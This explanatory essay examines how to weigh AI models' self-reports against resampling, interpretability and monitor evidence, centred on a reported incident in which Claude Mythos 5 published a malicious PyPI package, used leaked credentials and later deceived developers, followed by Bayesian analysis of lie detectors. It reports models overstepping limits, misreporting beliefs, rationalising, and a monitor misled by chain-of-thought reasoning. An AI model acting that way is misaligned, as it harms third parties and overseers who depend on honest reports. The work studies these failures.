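Anthropic had given the model, Claude Mythos 5, a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did have access. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security firm's database.

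The exercise began in a simulation, so the model's early statements that it was in one were true, but it kept making them once it was on the real internet. When it met bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Anthropic explained in July that the model hadn't recognised the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections, and had taken the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

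Anthropic nevertheless concluded in July that Mythos 5 had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers intend. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, admitting that it had relied only on the model's word. The July explanation had also spread beyond the company's blog. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses a critic, Nathan Calvin, whose complaints include a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals and was later walked back.

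### One piece of evidence at a time

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, Anthropic took each result that the model's commands had returned during the incident and showed it, without any context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly did so in its chain of thought only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and didn't address whether the other 27% came from a real system.

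So the model could recognise the evidence. The gap between 79% and 1% is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. They also didn't know that Anthropic had described the environment as a simulation, and that description is a good reason to expect realistic fakes. Anthropic had made this point in July, when it wrote that such exercises commonly include realistic details. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original instructions and leave out only the model's plans and earlier actions.

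Reruns with other Claude models help fill this gap. The researchers gave each model the full transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of its own reruns. Every other model held back more often, most in more than half of their reruns, and Claude Opus 5 held back in all of its reruns. All the models had the same instructions and evidence, so those can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. But the other models were continuing a transcript they hadn't written, which may have made it easier for them to change course.

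An internal research model, which had broken into another organisation's systems, showed a smaller gap. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. In its chain of thought, it interpreted 31% of the evidence as pointing to reality, while a separate copy interpreted 66% that way. When the researchers pointed out that it had explained away evidence of reality and asked whether this was biased, it at least partly agreed every time. A model inclined to agree with its questioner would have done the same, but in 28% of its answers the research model also changed its mind and concluded that the environment was real.

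### Questions in the middle of the attack

Researchers can also cut off a recorded run at any point, add a question from a human and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 transcript, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on uploading the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, that share had fallen to about 15%. The model became more confident that it was in a simulation while the evidence against this built up.

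Some of the changes had nothing to do with new evidence. In long runs, software periodically replaces the transcript with a condensed version to save space. After the first replacement, acknowledgement fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model published its package. It jumped to about 40% after the second. The model's belief was not very settled, since it depended so heavily on how the software condensed the notes.

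The answers also depended on who the model thought would read them. When the researchers told the model that its reply was a private note the operators wouldn't see, acknowledgement of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with humans, and changing a story to suit the audience is a common sign of deception. But the offer of privacy may also have led the model to think it had something to confess. Researchers could check this by making the same offer in a harmless exercise. If acknowledgement doubled there too, the offer would be making the model more likely to say yes whether or not there was harm.

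When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly a simulation. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% at most after being reminded that it had promised not to take the step against a real target.

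Anthropic argues that when answers contradict each other like this, at least one can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. That is too strong, since people can honestly revise an estimate when challenged. But the challenge contained no evidence that the target was simulated, so it gave the model no grounds for a lower estimate. It did give the model an incentive to lower the estimate, because continuing was hard to justify at 5%.

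A more basic limitation of these follow-up answers is that they are self-reports too. They varied with the wording of the question, and "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Anyone who uses the model's early admissions to show that its later denials were false is still trusting a self-report.

### Changing the evidence

Resampling avoids that problem by measuring what the model does. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was exploring the systems it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Before each rerun, the researchers edited the latest results to look more real or more fake, for instance by adding certificate information, and then let the model continue for five turns.

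At action 67, evidence of realism raised the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". At action 58, editing the evidence also made no significant difference to what the model did.

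If Mythos 5 was attacking because it believed its targets were simulated, it should have attacked less when it was less sure of this. The result counts against that explanation, but less than the jump from 11% to 88% suggests, because "might be real" can mean a probability of 2% or of 90%. The edits may have moved the model from hardly considering the possibility to mentioning it as a remote one. When the researchers asked it after the edited reruns whether its actions might affect anyone real, only 17% of the answers acknowledged this, compared with 10% after unedited reruns, and the margins of error overlapped.

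An explicit statement that the target was real did change the model's behaviour, where a hint had not. The researchers inserted one line saying that the address was a live host on the public internet and not an emulated service. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. The difference between real and simulated targets must therefore have had some influence on what it did.

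Anthropic also tested whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. The researchers added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when it had taken one turn since then, and 40% when it had taken three. The cases differed only in how much work the model had done since reading the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also affected how the model read new evidence.

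All of these reruns began partway through an attack, and a model that has already misbehaved may carry on. In the longer ones, another Claude model had to invent the results of the commands. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often Mythos 5 would attack if it started afresh. The differences between conditions are more informative, because every condition has these flaws.

Resampling can also support a model's account of itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. Asked about this at various points, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. If that was its reason, more evidence that the company was real shouldn't matter, but evidence about permission should:

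| Edit to the transcript | Reruns that acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A record showing the company was years old | about 67% |
| A banner saying access was not permitted | about 23%, mostly only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The results fit what Opus 4.7 had said, but they don't prove it, since a model may obey a ban whatever it believed before. Opus 4.7 had also been careless about the belief. Its reasoning questioned ownership and authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

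In July, Anthropic was encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped of its own accord. But when the model was resampled from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, but the single original run had made its restraint look much more dependable than it was.

### Readings from inside the model

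Anthropic also looked for signs of unspoken doubt in Mythos 5's activations, using an NLA and a *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens picked up words like "probably" and "perhaps", which the model hadn't written, at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that it was real. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout run by the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real Stripe page for a one-dollar payment.

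Anthropic checked that the text around these readings contained no words questioning whether the environment was real. But the verbaliser that writes the descriptions could have added the word "real" itself. It is a copy of the model, and copies of Mythos 5 judged most of this evidence to be real when they saw it out of context. Given an activation that represents a convincing Stripe page, it might write "real" even if the activation contained only evidence that the page was real, and not a belief that it was. It would help to know how often the NLA writes "real" about convincing pages in an actual simulation.

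The NLA sometimes also described the model as rationalising. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless (about 4%), the descriptions repeatedly included phrases like "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be benign, since the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing and the NLA may just have described the text.

For the internal research model, Anthropic added a control. It found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but then continued its task, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but it may have been too small to show much, because the model said it wouldn't attack real targets and then stopped in only 15 answers. At a rate of 10 in 210, one would expect fewer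 than one of those 15 to show signs of rationalisation even if stopping made no difference.

Anthropic says the readings are inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its beliefs. The case against its July conclusion would be about as strong without the readings.

### Bias, indifference or misreporting

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation but read the evidence with a bias, that would explain why it grew more confident as it went on and why it avoided the real PyPI once a notice had removed all doubt. It wouldn't explain why making the target look more real had so little effect on its behaviour, or why it admitted more in private.

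Perhaps it made little difference to the model whether its targets were real. In five places in its chain of thought, it responded to signs that they were real by noting that the next step would work either way. Once online, it never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although it did look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. But none of the five remarks came when it was considering a harmful action, and "this will work either way" may only be a comment on a technique. The model also did not ignore the notice that the host was real, as a completely indifferent model would have.

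The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence of indifference, from a separate incident in July. During a test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The question may have prompted the model to consider harm it would otherwise have ignored. In that case, the model could have concluded that attacking would harm real people, but may not have had this in mind when it attacked.

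Anthropic ran its own replays of AISI's incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), before the attack began, the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it could harm real people. This cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%. The prospect of harming people therefore mattered at the start, which is hard to explain if the model was simply indifferent. Once the model had taken several steps in the attack, it stopped in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

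Only the private notes and the NLA readings directly suggest that Mythos 5 was misreporting its beliefs, and both have innocent explanations. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The best explanation seems to be a mixture of bias and recklessness, which is roughly what Anthropic concluded. Mythos 5 went ahead despite a serious chance that its targets were real, then interpreted the evidence to fit its plan. This is enough to reject the July explanation, because the model's stated belief doesn't account for what it did, but it doesn't show that the model knew it was attacking real systems and lied about it.

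### Why Anthropic still trusts the written reasoning most

Anthropic still says that it trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or interpretability. It says that researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two, and that the other methods are sensitive to implementation details.

This is reasonable if it means that researchers can be surer what the evidence *is*, though it seems odd from a company that had just retracted a conclusion because it came from a chain of thought. Anyone can read the transcript and confirm that Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation, whereas finding out whether an NLA description is accurate takes a lot of further work. The July mistake was to go beyond what the model had written and infer from it what the model believed and why it acted.

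Anthropic also says it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as those from resampling. Language models graded most of the answers in its study, and a grader that is too lenient will usually be too lenient in every condition, so the difference between conditions can still be accurate. This is in some tension with trusting chains of thought most. Perhaps the researchers needed the chain of thought to know what to test, since they probably wouldn't have thought of editing certificates if the model hadn't written about them.

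The same reasoning that misled Anthropic's staff in July also misled one of its monitors, a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 that reviews transcripts after the fact, mainly for sabotage but also for unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because it judged from the chain of thought that they were permitted. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and kept the commands and their results, it flagged about 50%.

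Hiding the chain of thought from monitors entirely could make them miss attacks. The internal research model's monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model hadn't noticed and written down the harm it was causing. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have someone look at any transcript where the two results disagree. That would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, but it would also raise many false alarms, since without the reasoning that explains it, an attack in a real simulation looks much like a real attack.

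Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that people who test models treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

### What outside investigators add

When Anthropic published its July explanation, nobody outside the company could check it. A commenter in the online discussion *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* complained that it was hard to judge what had happened without the transcripts. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

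The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In August, before the review had properly begun, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it found a set that its July search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

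METR has since published other work on Anthropic under different terms, including two reports that are separate from the investigation of the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say it made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions. The second, a November report covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, used interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data to examine how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

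An outside investigator has less reason to prefer the explanation that makes the developer look best. In July, the explanation that "the model thought it was a simulation" pointed to a configuration error, which is easier to fix than a model's character. AISI was more careful about its own incident, though it had much the same kind of evidence as Anthropic had in July. AISI wrote in its August report, as Willison quotes it, that it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people, and it left the question open until it had run experiments.

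An investigator with no stake in the answer can still have weak evidence. METR, which is independent of OpenAI, had already investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. In August it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. To the extent that this conclusion rests on the agents' written reasoning, it is open to the same objection as Anthropic's July conclusion. A better test would be to rerun the agents and give them the scoring rules at the start. If they still broke in, trying to find out how the scoring worked couldn't fully explain their behaviour.

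If two teams read the same transcripts and believe the same chain of thought, they will make the same mistake if that chain of thought is wrong. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence, as does agreement between two brain measures fitted to the same reports. An outside team adds more if it can run its own experiments. Anthropic said in July that METR's review would include access to the models, which would let METR design its own edits as well as reread Anthropic's.

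AISI's investigation began with a different incident and a different test. It found the same pattern of invalid justifications in Mythos 5, and similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic's results therefore probably don't just reflect a quirk of its own test or of one transcript.

Outsiders may also disagree about what the same results mean. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. Simulations alone can't easily settle this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model that concludes it is in a simulation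 during one of these replications is correct.

### When a log settles the matter

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one case it said it had used a laptop outside the chat. When users challenged it, it often defended the claim with more invented details. The lack of a tool was enough to establish that o3 hadn't run the code, whatever it believed.

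The model's actions in AISI's incident are also evidence of its intent. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that when another GitHub user flagged Mythos 5's code as malicious, the model denied doing anything wrong, replaced the harmful part with a new variant and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. If it had been fixing an accident, it would have removed the harmful code. The model had written in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently also decided that the developers were part of the test. Even if it sincerely believed that, it was still trying to deceive them, so we can call the statement a lie without settling what it believed about the simulation.

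Other disputes are about which part of a system had which information. In November 2026 the head of Keeper, an AI matchmaking company, accused Claude of secretly removing members' skin-tone preferences from the company's code. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), he published a timeline drawn from work logs, messages and code history. Claude had told an engineer that the preferences would stay, and hours later one of its agents deleted them. The next month, Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included.

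Anthropic denies that Claude was sabotaging anyone's work. The timeline comes from one side of the dispute, and the summary was written by a rival company's model that Keeper had asked to look for sabotage. If the logs are accurate, Claude's statements about the code were false. It is less clear whether Claude was lying, because several agents were working on the code and the one that wrote a message may not have known what another had deleted. Eleven minutes after drafting the message that everything was in, Claude noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences left about looks, so it may have discovered the problem only after writing the message. The full logs could help settle this, since they should show whether the deletion was in the text Claude had in front of it when it wrote the message, and whether it corrected the message afterwards.

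## Combining a report with conflicting evidence

Full logs might settle the dispute over Keeper's code. More often, the evidence against a report is a probe reading or a set of reruns, which can also be wrong, so someone has to decide how much it should change their mind. Pauen advises looking for the explanation that best accounts for all the evidence, including the report. Bayes' rule is a similar way to weigh the evidence using numbers. Working through even rough numbers can reveal mistakes that are otherwise easy to miss.

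### An invented case

The *odds* of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% therefore means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

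Here is an invented example. A developer wants to know whether a model is in some hidden state, such as pursuing an objective it hasn't disclosed. Suppose that:

- before any testing, the probability is 5%;
- a probe detects the state in 90% of the cases where it is present, and gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases where it is absent;
- when asked, the model denies being in the state in 80% of the cases where it is in it, and in 98% of the cases where it isn't.

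The probe raises an alarm and the model denies it. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18 for the alarm and 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 for the denial. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives (1/19) × 18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.77, or a probability of 0.77/1.77 ≈ 44%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 are in the state. The probe flags 450 of them, and 360 of those deny being in the state. Of the other 9,500, the probe flags 475, and about 466 of those deny it. So of the roughly 826 models that the probe flags and that deny being in the state, 360 are in it.

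Without the denial, the probability that the model is in the state would have been 49%, so the denial deserves only a little weight. But the alarm doesn't justify overriding the denial either. The probe catches 90% of cases, which means that a model in the state has a 90% chance of setting off the alarm. It doesn't follow that this model has a 90% chance of being in the state because the alarm went off.

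The multiplication also assumes that, among models in the state, those that trigger the probe are as likely to deny being in it as those that don't. This could be false if the training that taught some models to deny the state also made the state harder to detect. The models in the state that the probe flags would then mostly be ones that admit it, and a denial from a flagged model would be stronger evidence that it isn't in the state than the calculation implies.

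### Where the error rates come from

The example takes the probe's error rates as given. To measure them for a lie detector, researchers need models known to believe the opposite of what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just say it by reflex.

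The researchers therefore trained 13 models to state the hidden belief in their chains of thought and deny it in their answers. One wrote in its chain of thought that the user was female, then answered that it had no information about her gender. To check that such beliefs extended beyond the training examples, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on them indirectly. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, which marks the speaker's gender, the model trained to believe the user was female used the feminine forms.

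Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors, scoring each by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 50%. When they instructed models to lie, two probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions scored between 81% and 85%. On the models trained to lie, the same three scored 52%, 65% and 50%. A judge that read the chain of thought scored 82%, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The probe in the invented example has a balanced accuracy of 92.5%, which is optimistic for models trained to lie.

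Balanced accuracy isn't enough to calculate an alarm's likelihood ratio. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 65% might flag 35% of lies and 5% of honest statements, which gives a ratio of 7. Another with the same score might flag 65% of lies and 35% of honest statements, which gives a ratio of less than 2.

An alarm and a pass can also differ in strength as evidence. An earlier study had reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. When Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in how the study's released code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. An alarm from that probe is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a lie by about 73 instead of 96. But a pass now divides those odds by less than 4 instead of about 25.

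Testing lie detection involves a circularity that more careful experiments won't entirely remove. Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that somebody can detect by some method, and nobody knows the error rates for other lies.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

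The starting probability can matter more than the quality of the instrument. With the same alarm and denial, a starting probability of 50% would have risen to 94%, and one of 1 in 1,000 would have risen to about 1.4%.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) has the best-known illustration. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The council was reviewing whether federal agencies should use it to screen their staff. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than it thought real polygraphs were:

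| Result | Spies | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 |

The test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of everyone else, so failing has a likelihood ratio of 5. But a failed test raises the odds that a given employee is a spy only from 1:999 to about 1:200, so almost everyone who fails is loyal. If the agency gave the same test to a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, about 83% of those who failed would be guilty.

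The agency could set a stricter threshold so that only 41 people fail. Two of them would be spies, and the other eight spies would pass. Passing would then lower the probability that someone is a spy from 0.10% to 0.08%. This is a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so passing would be about as informative as the denial in the invented example. Yet the National Research Council believed that many federal agency officials regarded anyone who passed as cleared.

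A developer who runs a probe on every conversation is screening, like the agency. If the developer runs it on the transcript of a known attack, they are investigating and can reasonably start from a much higher probability. The same reading may therefore be enough for a conclusion in an investigation but only justify a closer look in screening.

The council recommended using a failed polygraph only to trigger a detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against the employee. Doctors often screen this way, with a cheap test for everyone and a more accurate one, such as a biopsy, for those who test positive. The council knew of no more accurate test to follow up a failed polygraph, but developers can follow up a probe reading with resampling. Reruns take more compute than a probe reading, but in the invented example only 925 of the 10,000 models would need them. The base rate would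 also be much higher for the reruns, since about half of the flagged models are in the state, compared with one in twenty of all the models.

### What a second instrument adds

Suppose the developer uses a second tool that reads the same activations, has the same error rates as the probe, and also indicates the hidden state. If its errors are independent of the probe's, the odds rise from 0.77 to 0.77 × 18 ≈ 13.9, a probability of 93%. But if the two tools always make the same errors, the second was bound to agree with the first, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 44%.

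Real pairs of tools probably fall in between. Suppose that when the probe gives a false alarm, the second tool also gives one half the time, and that when the probe is right, the second tool agrees 95% of the time. The second alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the probability rises to about 60%. Reporting 93% would be a serious mistake, even though each tool's published error rates were correct.

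So the developer needs to know how often the second tool is wrong *when the first one is wrong*, which she can't learn by testing them separately. She could run both on cases where the state is absent and count how often their false alarms coincide. These cases should probably include conversations that merely discuss the state, since the same subject matter could easily trigger false alarms in two tools that read activations.

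A behavioural test might help more. Suppose the developer reruns the model in a situation where the hidden objective would change its behaviour, and the result has a likelihood ratio of only 5. If the test's errors are independent of the probe's, the probability rises from 44% to about 79%. So a fairly weak test can add much more than a strong one that repeats earlier errors. But she shouldn't assume the errors are independent just because the test is behavioural, since an unusual prompt might both trigger the probe and make the model behave strangely.

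Human examiners can also share errors. The National Research Council notes that if several examiners score a polygraph chart independently, the average of their scores can be more accurate than one examiner's, because their individual quirks tend to cancel out. If each examiner sees the earlier scores, they will agree more and the final decision will probably be worse. Giving them all the same precise scoring rules can also make the decision worse if the rules are wrong.

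Repeating a test has the same limitation. Robert Hanssen spied for 15 years while working for the FBI. The council thought three polygraphs of the kind the FBI used would probably not have caught him before he did considerable damage. If each test had a 20% chance of catching him and the tests were independent, three tests would have had a 49% chance. If whatever helped him pass one test also helped him pass the others, the chance would have stayed near 20%.

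### Why an admission usually counts for more

Suppose the model in the example had admitted to the hidden state. It does this in 20% of cases where the state is present and 2% where it is absent, so an admission has a likelihood ratio of 10. Without the probe, an admission would raise the probability that the state is present from 5% to 34%, while a denial would lower it only to 4%. An admission combined with the probe's alarm would raise it to 90%.

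This doesn't assume models are dishonest. As with Opus 4.1's reports of injected concepts, models often deny something whether or not it is true, but rarely admit to it when it is false.

If false admissions are common, the advantage disappears. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four hidden traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing academic citations on purpose. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the trait, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. If a model admits a state 20% of the time whether or not it has it, its admission is no evidence that it does.

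Leading questions can make a model incriminate itself falsely, because it may tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. When Cooney and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about deliberately doing badly on tests, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrongly incriminated itself on 6 of 11 questions. An investigator can estimate the size of this effect by asking similar questions about things that aren't true of the model. For the model that concealed its belief about the user's gender, the researchers also asked whether it knew the user's age or hair colour.

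A denial, or even silence, can be fairly informative if a guilty model would often have spoken up. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on a task. In 97% of them, the agent's reasoning recognised that passing the test conflicted with the specification it was supposed to follow. Two AI judges agreed that the agent's report to the user disclosed the conflict at least partly in 259 episodes, or 55%. If honest agents never report such a conflict, a report that doesn't mention one has a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 and more than halves the odds of cheating. (The researchers' keyword search had found only 95 disclosures. Anyone relying on it would have thought that silence was much more common among cheats, and so given it less weight.)

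These figures are averages, and disclosure varied widely between models, so an investigator should use the rate for the model she is investigating if she can get it.

Some admissions also lead to better evidence. If a model reports where it hid a file, an investigator can look there, and once she finds the file, the model's rate of false confessions no longer matters. Security officials told the National Research Council that polygraphs revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. The council replied that this may have been because people who believed the machine worked admitted things to the examiner. Those admissions could be true and valuable even if the machine was useless, so they weren't evidence that it could detect lies.

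### Training models to confess

Developers can try to make admissions more common. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI has trained models to write a confession after their main answer. OpenAI rewards honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so a model that cheated doesn't lose its task reward by admitting it. The confessions rarely failed to report misbehaviour (a low *false negative rate*).

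Chloe Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method. She trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. She then gave them tasks with a hidden harmful objective in their instructions alongside the user's request, and questioned them about it. Questioning detected the hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model, which lied. A score of 0.98 means that at least 96% of the hidden objectives were detected and at least 96% of the detections were correct. The trained models also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives, while the original model revealed none.

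Impressively, practice in admitting wrong answers to factual questions carried over to hidden objectives, but these objectives were in the models' instructions, so the models could read them. A model might not have the same access to an objective it acquired during training. Cooney and colleagues think training could probably give a model harmful goals without making it aware enough of them to report them, even if it were honest.

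Confession training may be most useful because it makes denials more informative. Suppose it raises admissions in the invented example from 20% to 90% when the state is present, and from 2% to 10% when it is absent. The likelihood ratio of an admission falls slightly, from 10 to 9. A denial now has a ratio of 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11. After the probe's alarm, a denial would lower the probability that the state is present to about 10%, instead of 44%, so it could outweigh a probe that is right most of the time.

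A low false negative rate alone doesn't show that a model has reached this point, because the rate of false confessions matters just as much. The model may also learn to confess to whatever its reward system classifies as misbehaviour, which may not be what it did.

Training the model itself could also make it worse at its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that holds the honest persona and is off while the main model works. But the report comes from the model with the adapter on, which isn't quite the model that acted, so its admissions need to be tested separately, as a verbaliser's output does.

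### When to act

A probability doesn't determine what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the hidden state is present, *F* the cost of acting when it is absent, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is present. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

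*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose releasing a model with the hidden state would be nine times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Delaying is then the better choice if the probability of the hidden state is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Here it is 44%, so the developer should delay, even though the model is more likely than not to be harmless.

Now suppose she is considering publicly stating that the model lied, and that a false accusation would be nine times as bad as failing to make a true one. The threshold is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so 44% is far too low. Even the behavioural test would raise the probability only to 79%.

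The case for the public statement is weaker than this, because 44% is the probability that the hidden state is present, and a lie also requires that the model knew about it. If half of the models that deny the state while in it have no access to it, the probability that this one lied is 22%. Even if more probes made the developer certain that the state was present, the probability of a lie would be only 50%. To raise it further, she would need evidence about what the model knew, for instance from its chain of thought or from behaviour that made sense only if it knew.

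A delay is also easier to reverse than a public accusation, and it gives the developer time to collect more evidence. Anthropic's decision to halt its tests in July had the same advantages.

The National Research Council didn't think anyone could measure the morale of a laboratory's staff and a slightly higher chance of catching a spy on the same scale, and it advised against using a formal cost-benefit calculation to set policy. But we can still use the formula to infer from a developer's decision how she weighs the two possible errors. If she refuses to delay at a 44% chance of a hidden objective, she is treating a needless delay as at least three-quarters as bad as releasing a model that has one. She may have a good reason, and making the comparison explicit lets other people ask for it.

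The harm from an error also depends on who bears it and when. The council observed that a false alarm usually does less harm before someone is hired than after, when the laboratory would lose a trained scientist. Similarly, a false alarm about a model may do little harm while the model is still in testing and a great deal once hospitals depend on it.

### Checks before relying on either source

In 2003 police arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the US-Mexico border. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had recorded their position with a GPS device, and Google Earth placed a marker for those coordinates north of the border. An appeals court allowed the marker as evidence because it considered the marker the product of a mechanical process, more like a physical object than a witness's statement.

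Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), argues that a machine that conveys a claim is a source whose credibility can be questioned, much like a human witness's. It can be wrong because of its design, the data entered into it or how it analyses those data. She opposes excluding all such evidence, but wants the opposing party to be able to test the machine with different inputs before the trial, and jurors to hear enough about it to judge its accuracy.

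For AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose four checks on self-reports. Each can be adapted to test an instrument too:

- *Intervention*. Change the information that the model says led to its answer, or the state that a probe is supposed to detect, and see whether the answer or the reading changes.
- *Agreement between methods*. Compare the report with evidence from other tools, preferably ones with independent errors.
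- *Stability under paraphrase*. Ask the same question in different words, and ask it several times. For an instrument, reword the text the model is reading without changing the state.
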